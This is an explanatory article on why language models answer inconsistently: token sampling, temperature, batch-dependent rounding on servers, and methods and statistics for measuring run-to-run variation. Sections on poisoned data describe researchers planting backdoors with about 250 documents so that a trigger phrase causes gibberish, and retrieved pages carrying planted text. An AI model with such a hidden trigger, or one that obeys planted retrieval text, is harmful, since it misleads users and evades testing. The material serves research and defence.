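# Inconsistent answers and poisoned data in language models: causes, effects and tests

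## How a language model produces an answer, and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models in chat products and also sell access to them through programming interfaces (APIs), so that other software can use them. Many people now ask them factual questions. The same service can answer the same question differently, and the difference may be harmless, since services commonly choose words partly at random. It may also mean that the provider has replaced the model, that a search returned different pages, or that someone planted text to change the answer.

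Each of these causes acts at some point between the question and the reply. Suppose a user asks a language model, "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, but Sydney is a likely mistake.

### What the model receives

Before the model receives a user's question, the product adds a system prompt (instructions from the provider or operator that come before the question), the earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes notes from previous chats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, calls this combined input the model's context. Two runs can have the same visible question but different contexts, in which case the second run does not repeat the same experiment.

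Users can inspect only part of this input. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps begins with a system prompt, which the company revises periodically. The revisions do not apply to the API, so the app and the API can differ even when the model is the same. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, which some chats without web search use, but it does not publish the versions for chats with web search on. In May 2026, an earlier text of the page, titled *System Prompts*, still listed the current date as an example of what the prompt supplied. A user who repeated a question word for word the next day was therefore sending a slightly different input.

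Some products add a step called retrieval. They fetch documents from the web or a private store and place them in the model's input before it answers. For the Australian question, this might be an encyclopedia entry or a travel blog. NIST, the US standards institute, points out in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that such applications have no separate channels for data and instructions. The travel blog, the system prompt and the user's question all end up in one sequence of text.

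### From scores to a reply

Software cuts that sequence into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model produces text one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal put the usual vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model condenses the whole context into one list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list, fixed by training. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (some models also add a constant). Because every score depends on the context, an extra sentence anywhere in the input can shift all of them.

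The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and p_i is its probability. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the service chooses the next token.

Suppose a reply so far reads "The capital of Australia is" and the next token can only be "Canberra", with a score of 2, or "Sydney", with a score of 1. (The scores are invented, and a good current model would have a much wider gap on such an easy question.) With two candidates, the odds depend only on the gap between the scores and the temperature T, and are exp(gap/T) to 1 in favour of Canberra. Lowering T raises these odds without changing the scores. At T = 1 the odds are 2.72 to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.731 for Canberra and 0.269 for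 Sydney. At T = 0.5 the odds are 7.39 to 1, and the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. At T = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the model would almost never choose Sydney.

Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts this setting usually treats it as a special case and picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that even then, a hosted service may answer the same prompt differently, because the results of its arithmetic can change with the number of requests the server processes together.

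At any higher temperature, the model draws the next token at random. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits goes into the reply. If 1,000 users asked the Australian question at T = 1, about 269 would read "Sydney", although all 1,000 used the same undamaged model.

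Developers accept this because greedy decoding tends to produce flat text and repetitive loops. Aboulalaâ also argues that if a continuation is correct in 45 per cent of similar contexts, a model is right to write it 45 per cent of the time, and one that always writes it over-represents it. This is persuasive for ordinary prose, where many continuations are acceptable, but not for a question such as the capital of Australia, where a model that answers "Sydney" 27 per cent of the time is wrong in all of those cases.

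Sampling from the full vocabulary can also produce nonsense, because every token keeps some probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply will almost certainly contain at least one, and the text after it then builds on that error. Many services therefore remove unlikely tokens before sampling. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a common method, top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. The set shrinks where one token dominates and grows where many are plausible. Such trimming removes gibberish much more readily than believable mistakes. With p at 0.9, for example, "Sydney" remains in the set at both T = 1 and T = 0.5.

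The chosen token joins the context, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the model draws a special token that ends the text. Small differences can grow because every later score depends on the tokens already chosen. Once "Sydney" is in the reply, a follow-up sentence about the harbour becomes more likely than one about the parliament. These differences matter more when software acts on the output. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps, one of which is to deny the request. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of a denial from 0.1 to 7.9 per cent, even though the scores are identical. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer make many more draws per question. Hydari and Iqbal suggest that sampling over a longer text may be enough to explain the variation between such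 chains, without any hidden random search inside the network.

A tester cannot always turn off random sampling. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, states in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or top-p and that these settings will be ignored if sent. Someone who sends that model a temperature of zero may therefore wrongly believe that sampling is off. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. But a user in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found by trial that gpt-5-chat-latest did accept the setting. These are second-hand reports about particular models, so anyone who relies on the setting should check that it works on the model they are using.

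### Where outside text enters

Text written by strangers reaches a model at three points.

In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) so that the tokens that came next in the text receive higher probabilities. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in this procedure refers to the world, and that a high probability means "typical, not correct". If enough web pages called Sydney the capital, pretraining would raise Sydney's score even if no one meant harm.

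Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller and more selective material, such as example answers and people's judgements of which of two replies is better. NIST notes that developers may collect some of this material from many people, which gives outsiders another way to add poisoned data.

Retrieval brings in text only when somebody asks a question. The model's parameters stay fixed after training until the provider installs another version, but a web page can change within hours. If an unchanged model gives a new answer overnight, poisoned training data alone cannot explain the difference. Either something in the input also changed, or random sampling produced a different answer.

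Data poisoning means placing material in training or retrieval data to change a model's answers. NIST uses the term more narrowly, for attacks on training data, and puts tampering with documents that a model reads at run time in a separate category. A poisoner may target particular questions, e.g. by planting many pages that name the wrong capital. Or the poisoner may install a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute deliberately built such backdoors. After training on as few as 250 planted documents, their models produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally.

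### Possible causes of a changed answer

Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes of variation by where they enter the system, from token sampling to live databases and web pages. Their scheme does not include attacks, so the table adds the two kinds that NIST describes, on training data and on retrieved documents. The table also has a separate row for disagreement among honest sources.

| Cause | What differs | Does it need an attacker? | Can the user see it? |
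|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw of tokens | No | Yes, by repeating the question; a single reply shows nothing |
| Server arithmetic | Tiny shifts in the scores | No | No; the other requests on the server are invisible |
| Changed wording or context | The text that reaches the model | No | Partly: the question and chat history, but often not the system prompt |
| Changed model or product | The parameters, settings or instructions | No | Only if the provider announces it |
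| Changed search results | The retrieved documents | No | Partly, if the product lists its sources |
| Ambiguous sources | Which of several conflicting claims prevails | No | Partly, by reading the sources; not if the conflict lies in the training data |
| Planted retrieval documents | The retrieved documents | Yes | The document perhaps, if the product lists it; its purpose seldom |
| Poisoned training data | The parameters, from training onwards | Yes | No; a backdoor may stay silent until the trigger appears |

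The causes can combine. Two sources that disagree may leave "Canberra" and "Sydney" with nearly equal scores, and sampling then picks "Canberra" in some replies and "Sydney" in others.

A change of model can be hard to spot because the name may stay the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind the API name "chat-latest" on 24 June 2026. Software that requested "chat-latest" after the update received a different model, and a developer who did not read the changelog could notice the change only from the answers.

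### Consistent, correct and uncorrupted

A model is consistent on a question if it gives the same answer each time, and correct if that answer matches the facts. It is uncorrupted if nobody has planted material to change what it produces. None of these properties guarantees another, as the two-token example shows.

A model can give inconsistent or consistently wrong answers without anyone tampering with it. With the original scores at T = 1, two users will get conflicting answers about 39 per cent of the time (2 × 0.731 × 0.269). If the scores are swapped, so that "Sydney" has 2 and "Canberra" 1, and the temperature is set to zero, the model will give the wrong answer, "Sydney", every time, barring variation from server arithmetic.

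Suppose instead that someone has added false pages to the training data, raising Sydney's score from 1 to 6 while Canberra's stays at 2. At T = 1 the model answers "Sydney" 98 per cent of the time. Its answers contradict each other far less often than the unpoisoned model's did, because the poisoning widened the gap between the scores.

A model with a backdoor can still answer nearly every question correctly. Anthropic and its partners tested their backdoored models on 300 clean passages of text, with and without the trigger. A tester who had only the passages without the trigger would have seen ordinary continuations and no sign of the planted behaviour. Asking such a model the same question a hundred times would not reveal the backdoor either, unless the question contained the trigger.

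## Measuring how much answers vary when a question is repeated

Before investigating why an answer changed, a tester needs to know the service's self-disagreement rate, which is how often it gives different answers to the same question when nothing has changed. If two replies from the same afternoon name different cities 39 per cent of the time, a different city the next morning is no evidence of a new model or a planted web page.

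### Repeating the question under fixed conditions

The tester sends exactly the same words each time, in a new chat. The tester should turn off memory and personal instructions, or can log out. The model name, reasoning setting, location and web search setting stay the same, as does the temperature if the service lets users set it. Making all the runs within a few minutes leaves the provider little time to change the service and avoids a new date in the system prompt. The tester still cannot control the other requests on the server.

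Comparing whole replies word for word would exaggerate the variation. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests for lists to three chatbots. Fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt matched word for word, but in 68 per cent of pairs both replies named the same item first.

The tester therefore extracts the claim that answers the question, such as the name of a city for a question about the capital of Australia. It is best to write down the rules, including whether two names count as the same item, before reading the replies. Refusals and requests for clarification are outcomes and get their own category, but a failed connection is not an answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used a language model to extract the lists, and two people checked 180 of them against the original replies. The checkers found no errors in the first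 items and errors in the full list in 1.1 per cent of cases.

Finally, the tester compares every run with every other run. Eight runs give 28 pairs, and 50 runs give 1,225.

### Choosing a measure of agreement

Exact match is the share of pairs in which the two outputs are identical, character for character. It suits labels, numbers and code, where a small difference can matter.

For questions with one short answer, pairwise agreement is more useful. If a model gives answer i with probability p_i, two independent runs will both give that answer with probability p_i². The chance that two runs agree on any answer is therefore the sum of the squared shares:

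agreement = Σ_i p_i²

Agreement is 0.61 for the model that contradicted itself 39 per cent of the time on Australia's capital. In a small sample, counting the pairs directly is safer. Suppose five of eight runs say Canberra and three say Sydney. The Canberra runs form 10 agreeing pairs and the Sydney runs form 3, so 13 of the 28 pairs agree, or 46 per cent. Adding the squares of the observed shares would give 53 per cent, which is too high because it also compares each run with itself.

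The Jaccard index compares two lists without regard to order. It divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one, so two lists of five that share four items score 4/6, or 0.67. The index is easy to misread because it is not the share of one list that appears in the other. If a chatbot cites the same number of websites on two consecutive days, a score of 0.35 means that about half of the first day's websites appear again on the second. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, take a score of 0.35 between consecutive days to mean that about 65 per cent of the sources change.

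Where order matters, rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the two lists at every depth. If A_d is the share of the top d items that the lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) A_d

Here p is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower p gives more weight to the top of the list. Suppose one reply recommends Rome, Paris and Vienna, in that order, and another recommends Paris, Rome and Vienna. Their Jaccard index is 1. With p = 0.7, their RBO is 0.7, assuming the lists continue to agree after the third item. If the second reply had instead swapped Paris and Vienna, the RBO would be about 0.9, because that change is further down the list.

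RBO scores from different studies may not be comparable. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use p = 0.7 and extrapolate beyond the end of the lists. Schulte and colleagues use p = 0.9 and cut the sum off at the end of the shorter list. With this cut-off, even two identical lists of three score only 0.27 (1 − 0.9³), so their average RBO of 0.21 to 0.26 for cited sources is weak evidence that the order changed much. Scores for lists without a clear order can also differ substantially depending on whether the calculation treats tied items as tied or breaks the ties arbitrarily, as Corsi (2024) shows in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*.

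Semantic entropy is a measure for free text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several replies and put two in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" thus count as one answer. If P(c) is the probability of a reply in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

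SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Users of a chat product usually cannot see token probabilities, but they can calculate entropy from the share of replies in each cluster. Ten replies with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. A seven-to-three split between two meanings gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high entropy predicts wrong answers, using 30 combinations of question sets and older models such as LLaMA 2. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 69 per cent for an entropy that treats every wording as distinct. However, the clustering can fail. In one example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, which raised the entropy even though the replies agreed on the launch date. Entropy also can't detect a false answer that a model gives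 every time, because it is zero when all the answers are the same.

Small samples also make semantic entropy look too low, because they miss rare answers. According to *SENECA* (2026), such methods typically use only about ten replies. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a correction that estimates how many different answers exist, including those the sample missed. If n replies contain k different meanings, and f of these occur only once, the estimate is kn/(n − f). For ten replies with three meanings, two of them seen once, the estimate is 3.75 meanings. When all ten replies differ in meaning, the formula divides by zero, so the paper proposes a hybrid estimator.

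| Measure | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Labels, numbers, code | Counts a rewording as a new answer |
| Pairwise agreement | Questions with one short answer | Counts a near miss as full disagreement |
| Jaccard index | Cited sources and unordered lists | Ignores order |
| Rank-biased overlap | Rankings | Depends on p and on the treatment of list ends |
| Semantic entropy | Free text that makes one main claim | Depends on the clustering; too low in small samples |

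### Fifty runs of the same question

*Ask Again* is the most detailed measurement of this kind for chatbots as the public uses them. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues chose 200 questions that call for a list, in English or German. They took 150 from two existing prompt collections and wrote the other 50. The questions cover facts, health, science, local matters and products. Between 11 and 14 July 2026, they sent each question to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in, 50 times per chatbot from Germany and 50 times from the United States. This gave 1,200 combinations of question, chatbot and country, which they call cells, and 60,000 responses, of which they analysed 59,347 after removing failed requests.

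Two runs in the same cell named different first items 32 per cent of the time. The average Jaccard index was 0.60 and the average RBO was 0.69. Every run named the same first item in 315 cells, but every run returned the same list in only 65. Even when two lists contained exactly the same items, they began with different ones 8 per cent of the time.

A change to the chatbots during the experiment cannot easily explain the variation. Most cells took only a few minutes to collect, and runs further apart in time were no less alike. The web search activity that the researchers could observe also accounts for little of it. Two ChatGPT runs in the same cell had an RBO only 0.06 higher when they used the same search query than when they used different ones. For Perplexity, the difference was 0.12. Even when ChatGPT runs had the same query and the same cited websites, their average RBO was only 0.82.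 But the chatbots may not show all their queries and sources, so search could explain part of the remaining variation.

Changing the chatbot made more difference than repeating the question. To measure this, the researchers took the average agreement within each of two chatbots and subtracted the agreement between them:

penalty = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB

Here s_AA is the average similarity of two runs on chatbot A, s_BB is the same for chatbot B, and s_AB is the average similarity of a run on A and a run on B. A penalty of zero means that switching chatbots changes the answer no more than asking the same one again. RBO averaged 0.69 within a chatbot and 0.51 between two, a penalty of 0.18. For example, when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always put Kambala first, while Perplexity never mentioned it and gave the same three other sports every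 time. Each chatbot gave the same first item in every run, so a tester who used only one of them would not have seen the disagreement.

Differences between questions accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in RBO between cells, and differences between chatbots for about 1 per cent. (With so few cells per question, questions would have accounted for about 17 per cent by chance alone.) Answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones, but a question's topic did little to predict stability. Answers were also more stable for questions the researchers wrote than for those from the two collections. Testers who write their own questions may therefore underestimate how much a service's answers vary for its users.

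The results apply to anonymous use of three websites, through one data-collection company, in one week. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did not test personal accounts, longer conversations or APIs, and they did not check whether the answers were right. Their method cannot separate the effects of search, sampling and experiments that a provider may run on its users.

### How many runs are enough

Schulte and colleagues recommend seven or eight runs for monitoring whether a brand or source appears in a chatbot's answers. The number needed depends on what the tester wants to know.

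Suppose five of eight runs say Canberra. The observed share is 62.5 per cent, but another eight runs could easily give a different share. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true one:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For five of eight, the interval is about 31 to 86 per cent, so Canberra might be the answer in fewer than a third of all runs or in most of them. For 31 of 50, almost the same share, the interval is 48 to 74 per cent, which still does not quite establish that Canberra is the majority answer. If all eight runs agree, the interval starts at 68 per cent, so the service might still give another answer almost a third of the time.

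The simpler interval in many textbooks, based on the normal distribution, would shrink to a single point at 100 per cent in that last case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for small samples for this reason, and considers the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals as alternatives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on yes-or-no data. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. With 15 observations, the Wilson interval did so 96 per cent of the time, but the basic bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, did so only 69 per cent of the time. All these intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the underlying probability stays the same.

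Identifying the most common answer can take many more runs than checking whether an answer appears at all. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues drew small samples from their 50 runs per cell and checked how often each sample identified the item that most often came first. In about seven cells out of ten, this item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the lead was 10 points or less, samples of eight runs identified it 51 per cent of the time, and samples of 25 runs only 60 per cent.

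By a rough calculation, if one item comes first in 45 per cent of runs and another in 35 per cent, it takes about 300 runs before a 95 per cent interval for the gap excludes zero. With 65 and 25 per cent, about 18 runs are enough. When two answers are as close as 45 and 35 per cent, it makes more sense to report how often each occurs, with its interval, than to name a winner. Rankings of websites need the same caution. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sampled three AI search services repeatedly and found that many apparent differences in how often they cited particular sites were no larger than the random variation between samples.

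Someone who wants to know whether one answer is reliable should repeat that question. Repeats of one question do not show how the service behaves on others, so someone judging a whole service should spend most of the budget on different questions, repeating each enough times to estimate its self-disagreement rate.

### Separating day-to-day change from ordinary variation

A tester who asks a question once a day will see differences between days even if nothing has changed. Schulte and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity the same consumer questions daily for about six weeks. The average Jaccard index for cited sources on consecutive days was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic. When they repeated the questions up to ten times within a day, the index was 0.32 to 0.43, so almost all of the apparent daily change in sources was run-to-run variation. Brand names matched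 less well within a day (0.33 to 0.48) than between days (0.45 to 0.59), probably because the two collections differed.

It is better to build same-day repeats into the experiment from the start. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, did this for 30 days from 13 September 2026. Twice a day, he asked five chatbot configurations (Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus) to judge the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, on a scale from −5 to +5, as well as 15 hypothetical reforms. Each run used a new temporary chat, and the second run each day immediately followed the first.

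Because the answers are scores, Vasilyev measured the average absolute difference between two runs instead of a rate of agreement. For presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude configurations, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger for runs on consecutive days. It grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for runs 25 days apart, except for Mistral. Most pairs of different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, so scores usually varied more between chatbots than between runs of the same chatbot almost a month apart.

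The jump in variation from same-day to next-day runs is hard to interpret because the order of the items also changed. Both runs on a given day used the same order, but each new day had a new random order. Vasilyev argues that the order probably caused the jump, since one more day of news is unlikely to change the judgement of a years-old policy, and all five configurations showed the jump. This is plausible, but his experiment cannot prove it. A third daily run with the same order every day would have separated the effect of the order from that of the extra day. The slower growth afterwards does not have this problem, because any two days had different orders.

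An average over many days can also make a sudden change look gradual. The difference between Mistral's runs rose steadily with the number of days between them, reaching about 1.0 point. But the daily scores shifted in a single step on 27 September, when the provider moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of the product. He also found temporary shifts in Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus that the interface did not indicate. Testers should therefore plot each day's values as well as the average difference.

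The experiment used one English prompt for each set of items, and three of the five configurations came from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, also helped choose the items. Such judgements have no correct scores, so the results measure only stability.

### Testing the effect of wording

Repeating a question in the same words does not show whether the answer would change if the question were worded differently. To test this separately, the tester should write several paraphrases, check that they mean the same thing, and run each as many times as the original. If the question is multiple choice, each option should appear in each position equally often, and the tester should record the content of the chosen option rather than its letter.

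The formula for comparing two chatbots also works for comparing two wordings of a question. Suppose wording A gives "Canberra" in eight of ten runs and wording B gives it in three of ten, with "Sydney" in the rest. Pairs of A runs agree 64 per cent of the time and pairs of B runs 53 per cent, an average of 59 per cent. Pairs with one run from each wording agree 38 per cent of the time. The difference of 21 percentage points is the estimated effect of the wording beyond the variation from repetition, although ten runs per wording leave it very uncertain.

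Testers who leave out such a baseline can blame the wrong cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1 per cent of cases, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without the second figure, the first could look like gender bias. They also re-examined an earlier study of medical advice that had reported effects of gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrases. Using the same method, they did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the baseline does not hide every effect.

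A test of reworded prompts needs exact repeats as a baseline, because some answers would have changed even with the same wording. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared exact repeats with reworded prompts. At a temperature of zero, the number of different replies from gpt-4o-mini was 24 per cent of the number of runs for exact repeats and 57 per cent for reworded prompts. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9 and 27 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every reply was unique in both conditions, so this measure could no longer detect an effect of wording. Nicholson treated replies as different if their text differed at all, even if the meaning was the same, and tested only two small models.

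To check its own analysis tool, *ReJump* (2025) divides the standard deviation across three wordings by the standard deviation across three repeats of one wording. A ratio near 1 means that answers vary about as much across wordings as across repeats, although three values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Another check is to reverse the question. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks models which of two things is larger, and then which is smaller. A model that names the same item both times has contradicted itself.

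Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent when a program scored the answer options by their probabilities. When another language model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5, which suggests that the wording had mostly affected whether the program marked right answers as correct.

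But accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because some become right and others become wrong. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions. For 27 per cent of the questions, some of the 12 versions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one, even with random sampling turned off. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

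Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, convert each reply to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between replies to different paraphrases. This method does not require a known correct answer, but changes in tone also affect the distance, so a large distance does not necessarily mean that the replies state different facts.

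A model can answer consistently each time a prompt is repeated but change its answer substantially when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from the same experimental data, using two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list every time they received one prompt, but that list shared very few genes with the one they gave for the other. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, repeating either prompt alone would have suggested that these models' choice of genes was stable.

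## Why an unchanged model can answer differently at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet Nicholson still got different replies from gpt-4o-mini to identical prompts at temperature zero. The differences start with rounding, which can make the same numbers add up to slightly different totals when they are added in a different order. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other people are using it.

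### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right. Adding the first 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Both totals are wrong, and they differ by 10.

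Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if 0.0016 is added to 1 and then 0.0027 is added. The 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits, gives the same total in both orders. More digits make these differences smaller and rarer but don't eliminate them. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that cancel out to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals in Python's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

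### How other users' requests change the order

A token's score is the sum of thousands of products, and the earlier layers of the network compute many similar sums. These calculations run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many units that calculate in parallel. A server processes several users' requests as one batch, because a single request would leave much of the GPU idle.

Addition routines divide the work differently for different batches. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a chip with two processing units. If the batch contains only that row, each unit adds one pair, and the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, and the unit computes ((a + b) + c) + d for each row. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and each sum is rounded to three significant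 digits, the first method gives 1010 and the second gives 1000.

The batch depends on traffic. Modern servers admit new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch can change many times during a single reply. Other users' requests only affect how the GPU divides up the additions, and their text does not leak into the answer.

Thinking Machines calls a routine batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever the size of the batch. The usual routines for multiplying matrices, which account for most of a language model's computation, are not batch-invariant.

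### The older explanation, and why it fails

Many accounts attribute the differences to the GPU's parallel threads instead. In this explanation, each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The threads finish in a random order, so the rounding varies randomly, even if the server receives identical requests.

Horace He of Thinking Machines rejected this explanation in September 2025, at least for models that are answering questions. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. Adding numbers in the order they arrive can make a routine unpredictable, but the calculations that produce a token normally don't do this, because engineers have found ways to combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed. A server that receives the same batch of requests should therefore return the same replies,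 but the batch varies.

Yuan and colleagues gave the older explanation, but their experiments do not depend on it, because they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can test the two explanations by sending one request at a time. If threads were to blame, the answers would still vary. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) checked this while studying something else in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, and found that repeated single-request runs always gave identical output as long as the number format stayed the same. Testers can therefore remove this source of variation by processing requests singly and leaving the hardware and software unchanged, but only on their own machine, not on a hosted service.

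### Nearly tied tokens

A rounding difference usually leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. It changes the answer only if the top two tokens have almost the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of the same question produced identical text up to one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run.

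BF16 is coarse enough that rounding could close a gap as wide as the one in the first run. Those two probabilities correspond to scores about 0.125 apart, and between 16 and 32, adjacent BF16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step would have been enough.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary. They put exam questions to four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, on four types of processor, with other exam questions in the same batch. They ran each setting 50 times and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step. For about 90 per cent of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1 per cent, the difference reached 5 percentage points.

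Nearly all the large shifts affected tokens with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent. The scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax formula, which turns scores into probabilities, makes the same change in score matter less when a probability is near 0 or 100 per cent. With two candidate tokens at a temperature of 1, widening the gap between their scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent only to 99.1 per cent. Larger batches produced larger shifts. The size of the model made little difference, even between versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million and 12 billion parameters. How much a model's answers vary should therefore depend mainly on how often its top tokens have similar scores and how long its answers are.

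Fu and colleagues argue that the shifts also have a noticeable effect on text at temperatures above zero. An ordinary user would find this hard to detect, because distinguishing a probability of 50 per cent from one of 52.5 per cent would take about 3,000 runs under each condition. It is more of a problem for a developer who fixes the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, and expects the same text each time. The draws are the same, but the boundary between two tokens has moved, so the same draw can select a different token.

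### From one token to eighty answers

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions. The most common version appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match word for word less than 8 per cent of the time.

The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 replies split further at later tokens. When Thinking Machines replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that the batch caused the variation, although the test covers only one prompt. Thinking Machines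 did not report whether any of the 80 distinct replies contradicted each other on a fact.

After the first different token, the replies rarely match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time, and again on a server with changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched for all 512. After the first difference, the next token usually differed too. Comparing tokens position by position exaggerates the change in meaning, since an extra word near the start can shift every later word out of place.

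A simple calculation shows why long answers are more exposed. Suppose each token has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of flipping. The chance that a 1,000-token answer contains at least one flip is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

So about 63 per cent of such answers would diverge from a reference answer, compared with about 10 per cent of 100-token answers and almost 100 per cent of 10,000-token answers.

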